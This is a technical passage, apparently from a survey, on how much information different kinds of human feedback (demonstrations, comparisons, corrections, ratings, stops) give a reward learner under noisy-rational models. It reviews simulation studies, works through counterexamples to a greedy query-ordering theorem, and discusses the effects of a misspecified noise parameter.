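Bıyık and colleagues describe comparisons as much less informative than demonstrations, but they use a β of 0.02 for demonstrations in most of their experiments. Their formula for comparisons has no coefficient, which is equivalent to a β of 1. If the high-noise rule applied to both, a demonstration would provide at most 1/1,250 of the information in the best comparison. The reward gaps in their tasks may be too large for the rule to apply. In that case, the comparison provides at most one bit, and the demonstration can still provide more. But their choice of β assumes very noisy demonstrations, which weakens the case for ranking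 demonstrations above comparisons.

The result also depends on whether β multiplies total reward or reward per time step. In the ten-step example, β multiplies total reward, so the 10-point gap makes the comparison easy. If β multiplied reward per time step instead, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 1, and at β = 0.1 the comparison would yield only 0.0018 bits, a tenth of what the demonstration yields. *MAVRL* uses reward per time step for comparisons, with a separate β for demonstrations. The right convention depends on whether people find it easier to compare two long trajectories when small differences add up. The Boltzmann rule is compatible with both conventions, so a learner has to get this from data on people.

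According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating β requires a calibration reward function that the learner already knows, because choices can't separate β from the scale of the reward. The ratio β_C / β_D is easier to obtain, at least in principle. Each type of feedback can reveal its own β multiplied by the shared reward weights, so dividing one product by the other leaves the ratio. This works only if the Boltzmann rule describes both types well and the learner has plenty of each.

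Like Xing's model, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β differ between comparisons, depending on how reliable each answer is likely to be. For a very noisy person, the best pair is then the one with the highest β² × Var_θ(Δ), not simply the one with the most uncertain gap. In the cup example, if people's β halved because the very fast and very slow motions were unfamiliar, comparing those two would reveal less than a demonstration in the high-noise limit.

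## Simulated teachers: which feedback type tells a learner most

Ghosal and colleagues first found the reversal in a simulated grid world, then built the model with extreme and cautious options to explain it. The grid world is still the most direct test of the ranking, because it uses the same β for all the feedback types and compares them using the best available queries for each.

### One query in a grid world

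Each tile of the 10 by 10 grid has one of four colours, apart from the goal in the bottom-right corner, which ends the episode. The reward for a step depends on the colour of the tile, so θ consists of four weights. Ghosal and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 and consider 1,000 candidates spread over that sphere. A learner that considers them all equally likely needs about 10 bits of information to identify the right one. The agent's movements have a noise level of 10%.

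For each β, the paper compares the most informative query of each type: the best starting tile for a demonstration, the best pair of trajectories for a comparison and the best planned trajectory for an emergency stop. Demonstrations had the highest expected gain when people chose accurately, and comparisons overtook them when people chose noisily. The paper plots the three curves, but its text doesn't give the β at which they cross or any noise level at which stops reveal the most. The sharp change it mentions at about β = 1 is for the model with extreme and cautious options.

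The high-noise rule suggests why stops would do badly with noisy people. Suppose a map has one path of 25 red tiles and another of 25 blue tiles (25 steps was the limit when people later played the same game). If β is tiny, comparing the paths yields about 56β² bits, while a stop on the red path yields only about 10β², because most of the 26 possible stopping times are neither very early nor very late.

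The curves for comparisons and stops show exact gains, while Ghosal and colleagues estimate the gains for demonstrations from a small sample for each candidate θ. These estimates are correct on average for any one starting tile, but choosing the best of up to 99 tiles favours those whose estimates happened to be too high.

Suppose the simulation used five demonstrations per candidate, or 5,000 per tile. If the true yield of every tile were 0.1 bits, the highest estimate would be about 0.12 bits. If it were 0.01 bits, the highest estimate would be about 0.016 bits, which is 60% too high. The error hardly matters when people choose accurately and a demonstration yields several bits. Sampling error therefore inflates the estimates for demonstrations proportionally most at low β, where comparisons were already more informative.

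The search for the best comparison may instead underestimate how much that comparison reveals, because a 25-step episode allows more than 10¹⁵ sequences of actions and no search can try every pair. Both errors make comparisons look worse than they are, so the reversal probably holds. The exact crossing point is less certain, and more accurate curves would probably cross at a higher β.

This experiment measures only the expected fall in posterior uncertainty from a single query. It doesn't test whether the learner behaves better afterwards.

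### What a learner asks for when it can choose

A learner can decide what to ask by calculating the expected gain from each type of query. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that does this for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no ratings of a single trajectory. Before each query, the system draws random trajectories from the current state to represent everything the teacher could do. It then finds the best query of each type and asks the one with the highest expected gain.

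Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks with linear rewards. Two had eight unknown weights (estimating the weights directly and controlling a linear dynamical system), and two had four (landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings). The learner assumed β = 20 for every query type, and the simulated teacher made no errors, which should favour demonstrations.

On the three tasks that allowed demonstrations, the system asked for one first and then switched to comparisons, though it occasionally asked for another demonstration in the landing task. When estimating weights directly, it couldn't ask for demonstrations. It asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries, then comparisons.

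A comparison can yield at most one bit, so whenever the system chose one over a second demonstration, it must have estimated that the demonstration would yield less than one bit. This makes sense if the starting state stays the same, since an error-free teacher would give much the same demonstration again. But the way the system represents its beliefs may also have contributed. It keeps a set of possible weight vectors and, after each answer, adjusts all of them to make the feedback so far more likely. With linear rewards, the likelihood of demonstrations and comparisons has a single peak, so this adjustment pulls the vectors together even where the evidence is weak. This may make the system too certain, so that it underestimates how much information a second demonstration would provide.

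The scores for corrections are also questionable. Fitzgerald and colleagues give each possible correction the probability that it would win a comparison with the robot's trajectory. These probabilities don't add up to one. With 50 possible corrections, all as good as the robot's trajectory, each would have a probability of one half and the total would be 25. Unless the software rescales them, the result isn't a number of bits, and the early run of corrections may partly reflect this.

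Asking for the most informative answer ignores how much work it takes to give. In a second version, Fitzgerald and colleagues gave a demonstration an effort score of 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no rating 5, and divided each expected gain by the logarithm of its score. The learner then asked for more yes-or-no ratings, at the start in the linear system, midway in the weight-estimation task and throughout the landing task. The logarithm shrinks the differences in effort considerably. A demonstration has four times the effort score of a yes-or-no rating but needs only 1.9 times as many expected bits to be chosen over it. Dividing by the score itself would have favoured the low-effort questions much more.

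Averaged over the tasks, the system that chose its query type also did better than learners restricted to one type, both on the angle between the learned and true weights and on task reward. It also beat a method that always asks for three demonstrations and then for comparisons. However, that method picks its comparisons by volume removal, so its fixed order may not be the only reason it did worse.

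The most informative type of query also depends on the form of reward function the learner assumes, as well as on noise. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared learners that estimate only how much each feature matters with learners that also estimate the value a person wants it to have. For example, someone may want a cup at a particular height rather than as high or as low as possible. The learners that also estimated these target values asked for a wider range of feedback types. In this later work, Callaghan gave corrections probabilities that do add up to one. Learners usually did best when their reward function had the same form as the simulated teacher's.

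### Neural reward models

Calculating how many bits a piece of feedback reveals requires a probability for every candidate θ. For a neural network, θ is a long list of connection strengths, and a huge number of lists can represent the same reward function. Researchers therefore usually train an agent on the learned reward and measure its return, the true reward it collects. Some also measure how far the learned reward is from the true one.

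*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives a score to a cluster of similar state–action pairs, such as leaning forward while pushing off with one leg. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combined comparisons with demonstrations of both good and bad behaviour. *MAVRL* uses comparisons, demonstrations, five-point ratings and stops. Its network estimates uncertainty by outputting a mean and a variance for each reward, but the paper doesn't convert this uncertainty into bits.

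| | Tasks | Amount of feedback | Simulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot arm, three driving tasks | 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters, for each type | None at first, then random errors in rewards, scores, states and actions |
| Brown and colleagues | Half Cheetah, Ant, Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander | Enough of one type for moderate performance, scaled down in mixtures | Comparisons with β = 1, demonstrations from trained agents |
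| *MAVRL*, grid worlds | Three grids with cliffs, traps or sparse rewards | 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration, 256 stops | Comparisons with β = 5, demonstrations with β = 10 |
| *MAVRL*, control tasks | Acrobot, CartPole, Lunar Lander | 256 comparisons and 256 ratings, with 4 demonstrations and 64 stops (Lunar Lander: 32 and 256) | Comparisons and demonstrations with β = 5 |

In *MAVRL*, ratings have random errors of their own, and the chance of a stop rises as the agent makes worse moves.

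With error-free feedback, Metz and colleagues generally got the highest returns from descriptions and comparisons of descriptions, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Comparisons of trajectories had no general advantage. When the researchers added noise, descriptions were the most robust. Moderate noise sometimes raised the return, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise may stop the network from concentrating on tiny differences between similar trajectories.

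The good results for descriptions come from a simulated person who scores each cluster of states by its average true reward, which is close to reading out the reward function. Real people may find clusters hard to score, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge. Noise levels are also hard to compare across feedback types, because errors of the same nominal size in a rating and in a robot's movements may not correspond to the same β.

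Brown and colleagues measured final return in each task's own units, shown here with standard errors:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
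| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Good demonstrations did much better than comparisons on three tasks and about equally well on Half Cheetah. In Cliff Walking, an agent that never reaches the goal loses one point per step for 250 steps, so a score of −252 means that the agent learned almost nothing useful from comparisons. But the researchers excluded Cliff Walking runs with extremely low rewards, including 3 of the 16 runs with good demonstrations alone and none of those with comparisons alone, which makes the advantage of demonstrations on that task look larger than it was.

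*MAVRL* reports returns on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is an agent trained on the true reward:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
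| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

In two of the three grids, one demonstration gave a higher return than 64 comparisons. In the grid with a trap, comparisons did much better. Using all four feedback types gave good results on every task, but the learner also received more feedback in total.

### Why equal counts are not equal bits

Metz and colleagues use 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type, but the most these could reveal varies widely by type. A comparison yields at most one bit and a ten-point rating at most 3.3, so the limits are 10,000 and about 33,000 bits. The actual gains are lower because a partly trained network can already predict the answers to many comparisons, and because the researchers divide the range of returns into ten equally wide bands, which makes some ratings more common than others.

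Demonstrations also lose information, because Metz and colleagues pair each one with a random trajectory and train the network to rank the demonstration higher. As in the improvement model of corrections, the likelihood leaves out everything else the demonstrator could have done. Once the network has learned to rank expert behaviour above random behaviour, further pairs change it very little. The experiment therefore can't show how much 10,000 demonstrations would reveal to a learner that used the full choice set.

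Comparisons of descriptions generally led to higher returns than comparisons of trajectories, even though both are limited to one bit, so the number of bits isn't the only thing that affects learning. One likely reason is that descriptions refer to particular states and actions, whereas with a preference between two 50-step segments, the network has to infer which steps made the difference.

*MAVRL* does not use all feedback types equally often, and the maximum information they can provide also differs. In the grids, 64 comparisons can yield at most 64 bits and 64 five-point ratings at most 149. A stop in a ten-step segment has eleven possible outcomes, including no stop at all, so 256 stops can yield at most 886 bits. The single demonstration can yield up to 2.3 bits per step. Few queries come near these limits. For instance, the grid comparisons use segments from a randomly moving agent,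 and when rewards are sparse, two such segments will often earn the same amount, so the answer is random.

The ranking changed when each type was given the same count. In a further test, *MAVRL* allowed 64 pieces of feedback in total for each grid. In the grid with a cliff, ratings alone scored 62, comparisons 59, demonstrations 45 and stops 17. Stops had done best with 256 queries but came last with 64. Standard errors were around 10 points for most of these scores, which is too small to explain the fall in the score for stops.

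The fall in return for demonstrations is stranger, since the learner now had many of them instead of one. Return in the sparse grid also dropped, from 95 to 61. In Acrobot, cutting the number of comparisons from 256 to 64 raised the return from 74 to 98. A learner that applied Bayes' rule exactly and acted optimally on its beliefs wouldn't do worse on average with more feedback. So these differences must come from chance, the method's approximations or the separate search for training settings that the researchers ran for each test. They are as large as many of the gaps between feedback types, so the ranking of single types in *MAVRL* is weak evidence about how informative each one is.

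Brown and colleagues instead matched the types by performance. They found how many comparisons or demonstrations gave moderate results alone, then used half of each number when combining the two. This is reasonable for studying mixtures, but it partly determines in advance how the single types will compare. The types also differ greatly in size. In Half Cheetah, a demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, while a comparison involves two fragments of 32 steps.

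These three studies mostly draw comparison pairs at random, and none selects them for information gain. The high-noise rule predicts that a very noisy demonstration with many options gives nearly twice as much information as a random comparison. Good results for demonstrations in these studies therefore don't contradict the reversal in Ghosal and colleagues' grid world, where comparisons used pairs chosen by a search for the best one.

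### Accurate rewards and high returns

*MAVRL* also reports the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one in the grid worlds. This measure is unaffected by differences that never change which behaviour is best, such as multiplying every reward by two.

| Grid | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
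| Sparse rewards | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.413 | 0.383 |
| Trap | 0.627 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.719 | 0.520 |

In the first two grids, the demonstration produced a less accurate reward than the comparisons but a higher return. In the grid with a cliff, ratings and stops produced equally accurate rewards, but their returns were 41 and 84. A reward function can be wrong about most of the grid and still lead the agent along the right route. The network's uncertainty estimates fit this explanation, since after demonstrations they were low along the demonstrated paths and high over large areas elsewhere.

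Metz and colleagues found the same mismatch in larger tasks. The correlation between learned and true rewards, measured on separate data, was only weakly related to the agents' return. In the Ant task, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but agents trained on them performed poorly. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations, particularly after learning from demonstrations. A reward for resembling an expert can produce expert behaviour without matching the true reward's values.

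The extra accuracy can still be useful when conditions change. *MAVRL* kept the learned rewards fixed, made movement less reliable in two of the grids and trained new agents. Returns fell more slowly with rewards learned from all four types of feedback than with rewards learned from one. The combined rewards had also given higher returns before the change, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. But unreliable movement takes an agent to squares it would otherwise avoid, and a single demonstration reveals little about what those squares are worth.

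## Simulations of repeated queries: demonstrations first, comparisons later

How much a query reveals depends on what the learner already knows, so the most useful query at the start may be a poor choice later. Suppose a robot can take four routes through a house. The quickest crosses three rugs. The others cross two, one and none, but take 4, 12 and 24 seconds longer than the quickest. The learner knows that the person wants to save time, but not how many extra seconds they would accept to keep the robot off one rug. It considers sixteen values equally likely (0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 15.5 seconds), so it needs 4 bits of information to identify the right one.

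Someone who makes no errors demonstrates the quickest route if their value is below 4 seconds, the two-rug route if it is between 4 and 8, the one-rug route if it is between 8 and 12, and the last route if it is above 12. The first demonstration therefore yields 2 bits, and a second adds no information because the person takes the same route again.

A comparison yields only one bit, but the learner can keep finding pairs that halve the remaining candidates. For example, to find out whether the value is above 2 seconds, it can ask for a comparison between the two-rug route and the quickest route with a 2-second wait at the start. Nobody would demonstrate that wait, because setting off at once is always better.

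| Queries so far | Demonstrations only (total bits) | Comparisons only (total bits) | One demonstration, then comparisons (total bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

### Diminishing returns

Earlier answers can only lower the expected value of a query the learner fixed in advance. They make its answer easier to predict on average, which lowers H(answer), but they don't change the person's noise as long as the person's mistakes are independent.

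A surprising answer can still make the next query more valuable. In the earlier rug example, when the learner is 90% sure of θ_A, a question is worth 0.211 bits. Asking again is worth only 0.030 bits if the person says "round", but 0.531 bits if they give the surprising answer, "across". The average over both answers is 0.12 bits, less than the first question's 0.211.

The rule also doesn't cover a learner that picks each question after hearing the last answer, because an answer can make another question more informative than it was before. This matters for deciding when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. They prove that stopping then is optimal, but the proof treats later questions as if the learner had fixed them in advance.

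Suppose there are four candidates with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and people make no errors. One question separates the first two candidates from the last two, another separates the second from the rest, and a third separates the fourth from the rest. None of them yields more than 0.918 bits, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.95 bits, the rule stops immediately. But after the first question, two equally likely candidates remain, and one of the other questions would separate them, yielding a full bit. The two questions together yield 1.918 bits, more than their combined penalty of 1.90, so the learner should have asked them.

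The loss in this example is tiny. In simulations on four tasks, the rule stopped the questions close to where total information minus total cost was highest.

### Ten rounds of error-free queries

Jeon and colleagues tested repeated queries in eight grids of 25 by 25 cells. The learner asked its questions in four of them, and the researchers measured regret in the other four. The reward was a weighted sum of each cell's red, green and blue values, with unknown weights. Each grid had ten pairs of starting points and goals. The learner made ten queries, using only demonstrations, only comparisons or whichever type looked better in each round. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

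Demonstrations shrank the feasible reward region quickly before progress stalled, while comparisons shrank it more slowly but kept refining it. The learner that could use both ended with a smaller region and lower regret than the one limited to demonstrations, and it reached that result in fewer rounds than the one limited to comparisons.

Learning stalls for the same reason as in the house with three rugs. The four query grids had only 40 start-goal pairs, and an error-free person shows the best path for each. No number of these demonstrations can distinguish two candidates that agree on all 40 best paths. Comparisons could also use worse paths, which the researchers generated by adding noise to the planning.

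Jeon and colleagues propose choosing queries by information gain, but this experiment used the size of the feasible region left after the answer. It scored demonstrations by the average size of that region and comparisons by its size after the less helpful of the two answers.

For example, suppose a demonstration would split the remaining candidates 70–30 and a comparison would split them 60–40. The comparison is better on average, in the worst case and in bits of information. But the demonstration's score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and the comparison's is 0.60, so the learner, which picks the lower score, asks for the demonstration.

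This mismatch favours demonstrations and can delay the switch to comparisons. It makes no difference for a comparison that splits the candidates evenly, since either answer leaves half of them. It also can't explain why demonstrations stalled, because the learner limited to demonstrations never had to choose between the two types.

The lack of errors is a bigger limitation, because people who make no errors give the most informative first demonstrations, and a repeat from the same starting point adds no information. The system built by Fitzgerald and colleagues also moved from demonstrations to comparisons when it could choose between them, but its simulated teacher made no errors either.

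### How many comparisons one demonstration replaces

Bıyık and colleagues simulated people who answered comparisons noisily. Their learner started with zero, one or three demonstrations, then asked for comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true reward weights and the weights the learner considered plausible. They ran each version eight times on three tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm.

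With one demonstration, the learner needed 10 comparisons to reach a certain alignment. Without it, the learner needed 30 in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 with the arm. These numbers are approximate at best, because the paper describes runs of only 25 comparisons.

The demonstration thus replaced about 20, 25 and 10 comparisons, but it didn't necessarily yield that many bits, because each noisy answer provides less than one bit. The later comparisons that the demonstration replaced also probably provided less information than the early ones. A learner that chose its comparisons by information gain instead of volume removal would probably have needed fewer of them, which would make the demonstration look less valuable.

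More demonstrations didn't always help. In the landing task, three were clearly better than one. In the driving task, three were better than one only during the first 10 comparisons. With the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since the arm is hard to control. But these demonstrations came from a planner that maximised the true reward, not from a person using the controls, so poor quality would have to mean that the planner found bad paths.

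The learner's update rule is another possible explanation. The rule leaves out the normalising sum Z(θ), so a demonstration can push the estimate in the wrong direction, and three demonstrations then push it three times as hard. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Later comparisons can also make a learner perform worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. Learning from the demonstration and the comparisons revealed more about the task than learning from the demonstration alone. But when the method of Bıyık and colleagues lacked one of the features people cared about, it did worse as they answered more comparisons. Comparisons can refine only the weights a learner already has, so the method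 treated every answer as evidence about the two features it included.

### Whether demonstrations have to come first

Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that passive demonstrations should come before comparisons. Demonstrations are passive when the learner chooses nothing about them, including the starting point. According to the theorem, collecting them first and then choosing comparisons by information gain yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

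The proof uses the chain rule of information theory. Let D be the demonstrations, a* the answers to questions chosen after seeing them, and ã the answers to questions chosen without them. The totals for the two orders are

I(θ; D) + I(θ; a* | D) and I(θ; D) + I(θ; ã | D).

The first term is the same in both, so the theorem requires that

I(θ; a* | D) ≥ I(θ; ã | D).

In other words, the learner must choose its questions at least as well with the demonstrations as without them. This is certain if it asks only one question, because it picks the best one given D. But if it asks several, it takes the question that reveals most at each step without planning ahead, and these greedy choices don't always add up to the best series.

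The inequality can fail with just two questions. Suppose a person wants a robot arm to move either fast or slowly and either high or low, with all four combinations equally likely. They also want it to be on time, and the learner already knows how much this matters to them. The weights are (±1, ±1, 1), so the learner needs 2 bits of information to identify them.

The person demonstrates one of the four combinations with β = 0.44. They show the one they want 50% of the time, one with a single mistake 41% of the time, and the opposite of what they want 9% of the time. They answer comparisons without errors. The learner can use a comparison to ask about speed alone, height alone, or whether a particular combination is worth being late for. The person says yes to the last question only if that combination is exactly the one they want.

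| Gain in bits | Demonstration first | Comparisons first |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| First comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second comparison | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Without a demonstration, the learner asks about speed and then height, which settles everything. After a demonstration, the learner assigns a probability of one half to the combination it saw. Asking whether that combination is worth being late for yields 1 bit, while asking about speed yields only 0.87, so the greedy learner asks about the combination. If the answer is no, three possibilities remain, and one more question can't always separate them. A learner that planned both questions together would ask about speed and height and reach 2 bits.

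This counterexample works only if the number of questions is fixed. If the learner could stop as soon as it was certain, it would need an average of 1.79 greedily chosen comparisons after a demonstration, fewer than the two it needs without one. The theorem also holds for a learner that plans its whole series of questions optimally. The theorem fails as stated because it describes a greedy method, and Bıyık and colleagues note that greedy information gain has no performance guarantee.

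How many more questions a greedy learner can need than the best plan depends on the problem. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) describe a guarantee that, when answers are error-free, the greedy learner needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For 1,024 equally likely candidates, this limit is almost eight times as many.

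They also show that greedy information gain can do far worse when the learner only has to identify the group that contains the true candidate. This happens because some questions reveal almost nothing alone but a lot together, and a greedy learner has no reason to ask the first of them. Noisy answers create this kind of problem because each candidate can then produce a group of answer patterns.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* likewise warns that greedily maximizing information gain may not come within a constant factor of the best series of queries. But *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) cites a proof that the greedy method comes close under certain assumptions about the data, and reports that it works well on many real data sets.

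Bıyık and colleagues simulated a learner that received one demonstration and 15 comparisons on four tasks, with 100 random true rewards per task. One version used the demonstration to choose its questions, and the other added it to its beliefs only after the comparisons. Using the demonstration first gave consistently higher alignment, but the differences were small. The researchers used a single demonstration because, with more, the order made almost no difference. Both versions did much better than a learner with no demonstration, especially after only a few comparisons.

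Researchers still use this order. In a user study from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants saw three example trajectories that fitted the true reward and then answered 10 comparisons for each task.

### Why comparisons win with unlimited data

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) examines what happens as error-free feedback accumulates. In its small grid, demonstrations left the smallest feasible region after five queries of each type, but comparisons left the smallest region when queries were unlimited.

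The paper proves that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region than unlimited feedback of any other single type. Half of each proof shows that the region can't be larger, because comparisons could directly establish any ranking that the other type of feedback establishes. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory from a starting point is better than the others from that point, a correction shows that one trajectory is better than another with the same start, and a stop shows that stopping is better than continuing.

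To show that it is strictly smaller, there must be some ranking that only comparisons can establish. The paper assumes that one exists and explains where to find it:

- Demonstrations don't rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best. In the house with three rugs, the route with a 2-second wait provides such a ranking.
- Corrections can rank mediocre trajectories, because the robot may start with a bad path and the person may improve it only a little. This is why unlimited corrections do better than unlimited demonstrations. But they never rank trajectories from different starting points.
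- Stops compare a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself, so they say nothing about features that don't occur along it.

Comparing paths from different starting points can reveal preferences that demonstrations and corrections can't. Suppose every path from the hall crosses one rug and no path from the porch crosses any. Demonstrations and corrections from either place reveal nothing about the person's preferences about rugs, because all paths from the same place cross the same number. Asking the person to compare a path from the hall with one from the porch does reveal something. A robot that can't choose where it starts can't use this information in that house, but it might be able to in another.

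The paper's appendix reports simulations with 1 to 20 queries, using 100 random sets of feedback for each feedback type and number of queries. The grid has two unknown weights, so the feasible region is a slice of a disc. The first demonstration reduced it to a thin slice, and later ones hardly changed it. Comparisons started with a wide slice and narrowed it steadily. Corrections and stops stopped narrowing it much while it was still wide.

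Demonstrations had the smallest average region at every number of queries tested, and comparisons came close only at 15 to 20 queries. Only the calculation for unlimited data supports the appendix's claim that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of queries grows. How many queries this takes is unknown even for this small grid, and it would depend on how the learner chooses its questions. The simulations used random pairs of trajectories, so comparisons would catch up sooner if the learner chose pairs to halve the region.

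### Why one environment may not be enough

Even unlimited feedback of every type can leave a reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. The paper proves this by looking for a direction in the space of weights along which no two trajectories in that environment differ. Changing the weights in that direction doesn't alter any ranking there, so no feedback can detect the change. If trajectories in a second environment do differ in that direction, a large enough change reverses one of their rankings. In 200 random layouts of a grid with six cells, the region of weights consistent with all optimal demonstrations ranged from a thin slice to a very wide one.

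The researchers then built a teaching method that works across environments. A simulated teacher who knows the true reward first picks a few environments that together can provide every available constraint on the reward, then picks feedback within them. They tested the method on 50 random 6-by-6 grids and 50 grids with lava, holding out ten of each to measure regret. The baseline spread the same number of queries evenly over the environments.

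In the ordinary grids, the selective teacher achieved zero regret with every type of feedback, while spreading feedback evenly left much more regret. Averaged over both kinds of grid, the selective teacher needed 4.9 environments for demonstrations, 6.9 each for corrections and comparisons, and 8.9 for stops. The paper also reports near-zero regret in the lava grids, but its maps of individual grids show an average regret of 0.188 for stops and zero for the other types.

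With evenly spread queries in the lava grids, stops led to lower regret than comparisons, although in the small grid they had left the largest region. People stopped the robot just before it entered lava, and avoiding lava was the most important part of the reward. Two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons revealed nothing about that part of the reward. Stops can therefore be very useful when the danger is obvious, even though they reveal little about the rest of the reward.

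The selective teacher's results show how much well-chosen feedback can achieve. A real learner would do worse, because it doesn't know the true reward and can't tell in advance which constraints an answer will give.

### More data and more noise

Comparisons can also overtake demonstrations as noise increases. A very noisy demonstration can be worse than a comparison even as a first query, because the person picks from many uninformative options. When people make no errors, demonstrations usually start ahead and fall behind only because they stop adding new constraints.

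Noise can even let demonstrations keep adding information after error-free ones would have stopped. In the house with three rugs, error-free demonstrations never reveal more than 2 of the 4 bits. Let v be the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid a rug. A noisy-rational person chooses the two-rug route over the three-rug route with odds of exp(β(v − 4)), so a learner that knows β and sees enough demonstrations can work out v from how often the person takes each route.

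With unlimited data and a known β, noisy demonstrations can therefore also reveal how mediocre trajectories with the same starting point compare. Comparisons still have an advantage when starting points differ. The theorems about unlimited data assume error-free feedback, so they don't apply here.

Ghosal and colleagues object to always starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, because the most informative type of feedback depends on β. They recommend estimating how noisy the person is, then calculating which query would be most informative. In the earlier cup example, starting with a demonstration is the worse choice when β is below about 2.

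This objection can stand even where the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues holds. They assume that the person will give the demonstrations anyway, so the only question is when the learner should use them. A learner with one query left that must choose between a demonstration and a comparison faces a different decision. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that when a learner can actively request several types of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative and how burdensome each type is.

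## What happens to the ranking when the noise model is wrong

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β and then asking the most informative question. This works only if the learner's model of the person is about right, because expected information gain is an average over the answers that model predicts. If the model is wrong, the learner can calculate a large gain from answers that move its reward estimate away from the truth.

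In the rug example with even odds, the learner assumes that the person picks the better path 90% of the time. Either answer moves it to a 90–10 split, so it calculates a gain of 0.531 bits. Suppose the person is really right only 60% of the time. What the answer did can be scored by the change in log₂ of the probability the learner gives to the true θ. A right answer raises this by 0.85 and a wrong one lowers it by 2.32, so the average is

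0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 2.32 = −0.42 bits.

This average is the real gain, which equals the expected information gain when the noise model is right. Here it is negative, even though the learner becomes more certain with every answer.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a 2023 review, notes that choosing data by information gain is especially sensitive to a wrong model, because the same model is used to select the data and interpret it. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues add in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) that when the model is wrong, information gain favours experiments that only look informative. If a learner choosing between feedback types overestimates β for one type, that type's score is inflated, so the learner tends to request the feedback it misinterprets most.

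### Too high and too low a β

Underestimating the person's accuracy does less harm than overestimating it. If the person is right 90% of the time and the learner assumes 60%, the learner calculates a gain of 0.03 bits per answer but actually gains 0.20. That is less than half of the 0.53 bits available, but the learner's beliefs still move towards the truth.

For very noisy people, the small-β expansion from the crossover analysis gives a general formula. Write β̂ for the assumed β. The real gain is then

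[β̂ · (2β − β̂) / β²] × the gain with the right β.

Assuming half the true β keeps three quarters of the information. Assuming twice the true β loses all of it, and assuming three times the true β does three times as much harm as the correct value would do good. These proportions are the same for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, but they hold only while both the true β and the assumed value, β̂, are small.

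Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions:

- If the person makes no errors, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β, meaning that no other reward makes the choice more probable.
- The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β.

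If the model assumes that people choose less noisily than they do, one mistake can practically rule out the true reward function. When someone picks an option 2 points worse than the best, the likelihood of the true reward is at most e^(−2β̂), where β̂ is the assumed value of β and a higher value means less noise. This upper bound is 0.14 when β̂ is 1 and about two in a billion when β̂ is 10.

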